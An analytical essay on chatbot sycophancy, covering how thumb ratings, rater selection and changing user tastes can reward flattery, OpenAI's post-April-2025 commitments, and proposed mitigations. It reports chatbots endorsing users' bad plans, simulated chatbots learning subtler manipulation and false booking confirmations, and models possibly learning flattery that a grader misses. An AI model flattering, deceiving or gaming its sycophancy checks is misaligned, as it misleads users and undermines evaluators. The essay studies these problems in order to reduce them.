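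Wei and colleagues' model of repeated training assumes that people come to prefer whatever they see most. In the trial, this held for the cold versions but not for the warm ones. If thumb ratings behaved like the trial's engagement ratings, a warm chatbot's advantage would shrink as its users grew used to it, which would weaken any feedback loop that favoured warmth.

Participants with warm versions of the chatbot became less impressed by the conversations, but sadder at the thought of losing them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to have it again. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes after ceasing to enjoy them. Ratings of such a chatbot might therefore fall while return visits rise. OpenAI used both kinds of measure when it chose the April update.

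People liked the moderately warm versions best, which may help explain why ChatGPT users could enjoy some praise and still mock the April model for praising them too much. But even after 20 sessions, people still liked the warm versions more than the cold ones on average, so getting used to warmth does not by itself make people dislike it.

Warmth is also different from sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's friendliness and self-disclosure, not whether it endorsed bad plans. They found that warmth did not change helpfulness ratings. This agrees with the one-off experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated advice higher when the chatbot took their side, but not when its tone was friendly. Nobody knows whether people also tire of being told they are right.

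The trial offers some support for one explanation for the rise in risky Claude conversations. Participants who discussed emotional topics were more comfortable sharing personal information than those who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. Their reliance on the chatbot also grew relative to the other group's. People can evidently come to trust a chatbot more within a month, at least when they regularly talk to it about their feelings.

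Participants rated a new conversation each day, so a falling score could mean that their tastes had changed, that the novelty had worn off or that the chatbot had begun to repeat itself. The trial shows how approval of a chatbot changes with use, but not how a person's rating of the same reply changes over time.

Other trials have looked mainly at wellbeing. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Its four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Dependence is close to what Kirk and colleagues call "wanting", but none of the four outcomes measures how much people approve of a reply. OpenAI advised against generalising from the trial and its accompanying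 study of real-world use.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, their view of it had moved significantly towards their view of their own companion. The chatbot wasn't designed to replace anyone's companion, so much of the shift probably came from the users' own habits and expectations. Because everyone received the same chatbot, the study can't show how much its behaviour mattered. It does suggest that first impressions are a poor guide to how regular users will see a chatbot a few weeks later.

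### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests over GPT-5 in August 2025, and faced more protests when it withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had asked users in a survey for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) whether they would be upset if they lost access to ChatGPT or its personality changed.

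The protests are good evidence that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, though not everyone who objected was emotionally attached. People often resent changes to software they rely on, and a novelist who had spent months learning to get good drafts from GPT-4o had a practical reason to complain.

The protests are weaker evidence about ratings. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, even though the warm versions had become less engaging. Some of GPT-4o's defenders may likewise have missed it badly without rating its recent replies more highly than before.

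The protests also do not show that GPT-4o changed anyone's taste. People who had always liked warm replies would have been the most likely to keep using it and the most upset to lose it. Those who had found its praise tiresome may have left in the spring or been happy to switch to GPT-5.

The people who protested can't be taken to represent all ChatGPT users. Even if only one in a thousand of the 700 million weekly users objected, that would be 700,000 people, enough to make a great deal of noise. Users who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post about it. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled, so most use isn't the kind most likely to create an emotional bond.

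ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that 1.9% amounts to nearly 48 million messages a day. Counting messages may also understate how many people occasionally use chatbots this way. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 4% did so daily. Even if only a small share of ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, that could still have been a very large number of people.

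### A study that would separate the causes

To find out whether a chatbot changes its users' tastes or only changes which users leave ratings, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid assistant for several months. Participants would use it as they liked and could click the thumbs or ignore them, as in a real product. Everyone would rate the same set of replies at the start and again at the end, including people who had stopped clicking the thumbs or using the assistant by then.

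Let *F* be a person's approval of the flattering replies in the fixed set minus their approval of the candid ones, in percentage points. The change in average *F* among people who leave ratings then has two parts:

rater selection = later raters' *F* at the start − first raters' *F* at the start

taste change = later raters' *F* at the end − later raters' *F* at the start

Here, the first raters are those who click thumbs in the first month, and the later raters are those who click them in the last month. The researchers would weight each person by the number of ratings they left, because people who leave more ratings also contribute proportionally more to a company's training data.

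Suppose the first raters of the flattering assistant prefer candour by 4 points (*F* = −4) and the later raters prefer flattery by 12, a total change of 16 points. If the later raters already preferred flattery by 7 points at the start, 11 points of the change come from rater selection and 5 from changes in taste.

Some of this might have happened with any assistant, so the study needs the candid group for comparison. If rater selection contributed 1 point in that group and taste change contributed 2, the flattering assistant caused 10 points of selection and 3 of taste change. As in the earlier example of two groups of users, you could not work out this split from thumb ratings alone.

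Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are most biased towards agreement when the question is their own, so a fixed set of replies to strangers' questions might miss the effect. Researchers could ask each participant to describe a few personal dilemmas at the start, then write and save a flattering and a candid reply to each. They could show each person a random half of the replies at the start and the other half at the end, so that people couldn't repeat ratings they remembered.

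A trial of several months would be much longer than existing trials. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using the companion app Replika with an activity that didn't involve AI, and notes that earlier studies lasted three to five weeks. Tastes may take longer than that to change. The researchers could also move everyone to the same assistant at the end and repeat the ratings a month later to see whether any change lasted.

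Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in approval between them if everyone rated one reply, and fewer people if everyone rated many. A study of that size would not be unusual, since Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 3,500 people across their experiments.

The harder problem is ethical, because the study would expose people to months of flattery that the researchers suspect is bad for them. They could keep the flattery within the range found in existing products, watch for signs of harm and exclude people in a crisis. But excluding those people would leave out some of the users whose ratings and safety matter most.

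## What OpenAI changed and how ratings can be used more safely

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and would let users choose among several default personalities. On 2 May, it said that for future launches it would test models for sycophancy, formally approve each model's behaviour, sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers, and explain known limitations when it announced an update. It also committed to blocking a launch because of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the impressions of the testers who thought HH felt off could have blocked its launch.

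| Promise | Public record | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback | No, because OpenAI publishes neither the weights nor the measure |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Scores for GPT-5, but none in the May and August 2026 reports on default chat models | Only when OpenAI publishes the scores |
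| Behaviour problems can block a launch | OpenAI describes blocking tests for a 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra | Rarely, because the public may never hear of a blocked model |
| Opt-in alpha phase "in some cases" | The August 2026 launch post mentions none | Partly, if volunteers talk about it |
| Known limitations in announcements | Some appear only in separate safety reports | Yes |
| A choice of personalities | Users can pick a preset and adjust its warmth | Yes |

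### Feedback and launch decisions since April 2025

The promise about feedback matters most for thumb ratings and is the hardest to check. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 4 August 2025) addresses it in one sentence, stating that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. That could mean OpenAI dropped the thumb reward, gave it less weight or trained the classifier on different ratings.

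In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and daily returns were one of the measures that helped HH win its trial.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of safety report it publishes with major models, describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use. OpenAI introduced them as part of its response to the model's hacking skills and ability to act autonomously, so they don't show how it would treat a model that was merely too flattering.

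A launch in August 2026 more closely resembled the conflict of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on two new ChatGPT models, states that the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users. The drop was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments, released the model and said it would investigate why the simulated and live results differed.

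This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because it never promised to block a model over every worse score. The live experiments also tested for bad replies rather than thumbs-up, so they were better evidence than the April trial. But the simulations used deliberately difficult conversations, which may be too rare for a live experiment to include many.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), gives figures for the reduction in factual errors and links to the safety report, but it doesn't mention the self-harm result. Readers could find that limitation only by following the link, although OpenAI had promised to explain limitations in the announcement itself.

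### Sycophancy in GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI published its clearest measurements of sycophancy in the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. The card describes how engineers took conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This signal discouraged sycophancy directly, whereas the April update had relied on its primary reward signal to do so.

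OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts chosen because they could draw out a bad reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

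The live result is more useful than thumb ratings because its random sample includes replies that nobody chose to rate. But OpenAI did not publish the starting rate of sycophancy. If 1% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 0.3%, or nearly eight million sycophantic replies a day at the 2.5 billion daily messages ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. The fall was also measured against a version of GPT-4o that remained in use after the rollback, not against HH.

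A bigger doubt is that OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score and then used a sycophancy score to evaluate it. OpenAI did not say whether the same grader produced both scores. If so, a model that had learned to flatter in ways the grader missed would wrongly appear fixed. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term but may eventually teach models to flatter without users noticing. Something similar happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where filters removed obvious lies and the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

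Outside tests of GPT-5 were encouraging, though they measured how it handled mental health problems rather than sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting such problems, but that it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. An MIT lab found it much improved in simulated crises, but weaker at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

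In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI reported related tests in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and in the August 2026 report. In simulated conversations, 98.9% of the previous default model's replies were acceptable on emotional reliance, compared with 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this test.

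Neither of those 2026 reports gives a sycophancy score. Emotional reliance is a poor substitute, because a chatbot can urge a lonely user to phone a friend and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI seems to be working on the problem. About four weeks after the company released GPT-5.5 Instant, its research lead Michelle Pokras announced a new version with less sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol offers a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". But nobody outside the company can be sure that sycophancy has changed since GPT-5, or say by how much.

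### The return of warmth

Users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Less than a day later, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users, Futurism reported. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, so users who switched back lost that improvement.

OpenAI then made GPT-5 itself warmer. Altman promised a warmer personality, but one "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". Later in August the company added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. Saying "Good question" is harmless when the question is good, but a model that says it to everyone is flattering some of them.

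The changes continued for months:

- In October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition.
- On 12 November, OpenAI replaced the default with GPT-5.1 Instant, which it called "warmer", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills* (2025).
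- On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- On 10 February, OpenAI updated the same model again, to make its tone "more measured and grounded".
- In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* promised shorter replies that kept "the warmth and personality that makes ChatGPT enjoyable to use".

User demand clearly pulled the default model back towards warmth, but sycophancy didn't necessarily return with it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that tone and endorsement are separate, so a company could in principle make a model friendlier without making it endorse users more. To show that it had done this, OpenAI would need to publish the sycophancy score for each warmer version. For the August 2025 update, it said only that the score hadn't risen.

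Search Engine Journal reported that Altman argued the "real solution" was to let people customise ChatGPT's style. Simo made the same case on OpenAI's behalf in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, when the company launched GPT-5.1 with presets that included professional, friendly, candid and quirky. Choosing a personality helps users who find praise tiresome. It could also create a new problem if OpenAI trained each preset on that preset's ratings, which it has not said it does.

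In the earlier example, the 200 users in the second group prefer flattery. If they all choose a friendly preset, its ratings will favour flattery by 90% to 30%. Training on those ratings would make the preset far more flattering for the users most inclined to reward flattery, even though nobody's taste has changed.

### A minimum standard that approval can't buy off

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for bad advice. Engineers could instead set a minimum quality score and use thumb ratings only to choose among replies that reach it.

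In the earlier business-plan example, the primary reward was 0.70 for the candid reply and 0.50 for the flattering one. If engineers reject any reply with a primary reward below 0.60, they will reject the flattering one, however much users like it.

The standard has to apply to each reply. A model that gives the candid reply 90% of the time and the flattering one 10% of the time has an average primary reward of 0.68, so it would pass a standard that applied only to the average. A minimum average amounts to a weighted sum, because training enforces it by raising the weight on quality until the average is high enough.

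Even a strict minimum quality score has two weaknesses. First, milder flattery that scores 0.62 for quality and 0.80 for thumbs would pass and then beat the candid reply, whose thumb reward was only 0.50. Training would therefore push the model towards the most flattering reply that still passes. Second, the minimum relies on the quality score, so if OpenAI's primary reward partly reflects which replies users prefer, their approval can still raise a reply above the minimum.

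A minimum quality standard limits the damage from changes in who rates or in what raters like, as long as the people or models judging quality haven't changed as well. It doesn't show which of the two caused ratings to change.

### Asking later

If ChatGPT asked for a second rating after three months, someone who had put their savings into a foolish business could report how it turned out. Later ratings would also reveal some deception, such as the false booking confirmations in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, because a real customer would arrive at the restaurant and learn that there was no booking.

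Many of the people worth hearing from won't answer, though. Suppose ChatGPT endorses 100 users' bad plans and 80 of them immediately give a thumbs-up. Three months later, only 30 still approve. If 20 of those 30 answer the survey, but only 20 of the other 70 do, the company will measure 50% approval instead of 30%.

Users who rate advice later may also not see the harm it prevented. Someone who took ChatGPT's advice not to quit their job to start a business will never know how badly the business would have gone, and may remember only that the chatbot was discouraging. Later ratings could then favour a flattering reply that happened to turn out well over sound advice that prevented a loss.

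Collecting ratings later also gives the model more time to change the person who answers. Later ratings, like any measure of long-term satisfaction, can therefore reward the model for satisfying a taste for flattery that it created. It would be safer to ask people what happened than whether they are satisfied. For example, the answer to "Did you start the business, and is it still running?" doesn't depend on how much someone enjoys praise.

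### Asking a random sample, and asking the same people again

ChatGPT could show a rating request after randomly chosen replies instead of waiting for people to click. To detect a difference as small as 54% against 50%, researchers would need roughly 2,400 ratings of each kind of reply, which is tiny compared with ChatGPT's daily traffic. OpenAI has already sampled replies at random to measure GPT-5's sycophancy. In April 2025, it also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and asking a random sample of users would be a simple way to start.

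A random sample of ChatGPT users corrects for the missing ratings of people who don't click the thumbs, but it leaves out people who have stopped using ChatGPT. It also can't show whether the remaining users have changed their minds. To find that out, OpenAI would need a fixed panel of users who rate the same set of replies every few months.

The table applies each method to the two-group example, assuming that everyone who receives a request answers it. The panel has the same mix of tastes as the original users. Each cell shows the approval rate for flattery, then for candour. Before any change, every method gives 50% for flattery and 54% for candour.

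| Method | 500 of the first group stop clicking but keep using ChatGPT | 333 new users arrive with the second group's taste | 200 of the first group adopt the second group's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thumbs | 60%, 48% | 60%, 48% | 60%, 48% |
| Random sample of current users | 50%, 54% | 60%, 48% | 60%, 48% |
| Fixed panel, fixed replies | 50%, 54% | 50%, 54% | 60%, 48% |

OpenAI would need thumb ratings, ratings from a random sample of users, and ratings from a panel to tell why ratings have changed. If the thumb ratings change but the random sample's don't, a different mix of users is clicking. If the random sample's ratings change but the panel's don't, a different mix of people is using ChatGPT. If the panel's ratings change, people's tastes have changed.

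In practice, not everyone will respond to the random requests. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second responded, flattery would lead by 53.6% to 51.8%, even though candour is more popular among users as a whole. The company could reduce this bias by following up with people who hadn't responded and giving more weight to the kinds of user who rarely respond.

The panel also has problems. Its members must use ChatGPT normally so that it can influence their taste, but they may rate more carefully because they know OpenAI is studying them. Some will drop out. OpenAI would also need a comparison group, as in the trial outlined earlier, to show that ChatGPT had caused any change in taste.

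A panel also detects a change in taste without correcting it. OpenAI could keep training on the panel's first ratings, which would keep the reward from drifting but also leave out any improvement in taste.

### Penalising agreement

Engineers can also leave the ratings alone and subtract something from the reward when a model wrongly agrees. The sycophancy score in GPT-5's training did this kind of job, though OpenAI has not published a formula. Shapira and colleagues worked one out:

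corrected reward = r − λA

Here *A* is 1 if the reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. They asked how large λ must be for training not to make such replies more common than they were in the starting model. In the notation used earlier, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation, the answer is

λ = β × log(M_agree ÷ M_candid)

or zero if that is negative. *M* is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's replies of each kind. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to meet this condition, the penalty moves the model least from what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what training taught.

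In the business-plan example with a weight of 0.4 on thumbs, the combined reward was 0.66 for flattery and 0.62 for candour. If endorsing the bad plan counts as endorsing a false belief, the penalty λ is 0.04, which makes the two rewards equal and keeps the odds even, as they were at the start. But without the thumb reward, candour would have been 55 times as likely as flattery. The penalty stops training from making the model worse, which may not be enough if the model was already sycophantic.

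Penalizing wrongful agreement also requires a reliable way to detect it. Users often imply what they believe without stating it, and a reply can endorse a belief subtly enough to seem neutral. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They did not test their own penalty in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which researchers used the reward to choose the best of several replies. Subtracting a signal of agreement from that reward reduced sycophancy.

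Changes in the ratings can make a fixed penalty too small. In the two-group example, candour starts 4 points ahead of flattery and ends 12 points behind, whether the cause is rater selection or a change in taste. If the thumb reward has a fifth of the total weight, the 16-point swing adds 0.032 to flattery's advantage. At β = 0.05, this nearly doubles the odds of a flattering reply. Engineers would have to recalculate the penalty whenever the ratings changed.

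### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A recent alternative uses no human ratings. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for getting honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the respondents expected.

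The researchers asked a model true-or-false questions while a user pressed for one of the answers. For each question the model wrote a group of replies, and in each one it gave an answer and predicted how many of the group would answer "true". Each reply then earned

score = log(actual share giving this answer ÷ predicted share) − error in the reply's own prediction

Suppose the user insists that a false claim is true. Of ten replies, seven say the claim is false, three agree with the user, and all ten predict an even split. An honest reply scores log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, and one that agrees with the user scores log(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51. Every reply also loses 0.08 because its prediction was wrong. Training therefore makes the honest answer more likely, although nobody has told the model which answer is correct.

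After this training, the model switched its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues' method performed about as well as two earlier methods that learn from correct answers, and better than a third, but it needed much more computing power.

The researchers aren't certain why the method works. Removing the part of the score that depends on predictions eliminated the improvement, but a related rule that asks for no predictions and gives rarer answers a higher score also worked. They conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the improvement, but they had tested only four rules on one dataset.

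This reward doesn't use users' ratings, so it can't be distorted by which users leave ratings or by changes in their taste. But it also can't help a company learn what users need, so it would have to work alongside other rewards, including any based on thumb ratings. It also rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even when that belief is false. A larger gap is that the method hasn't yet been shown to work on requests for advice, such as whether to stop taking medication or put $30,000 into a novelty business, where the user isn't asking for "true" or "false".
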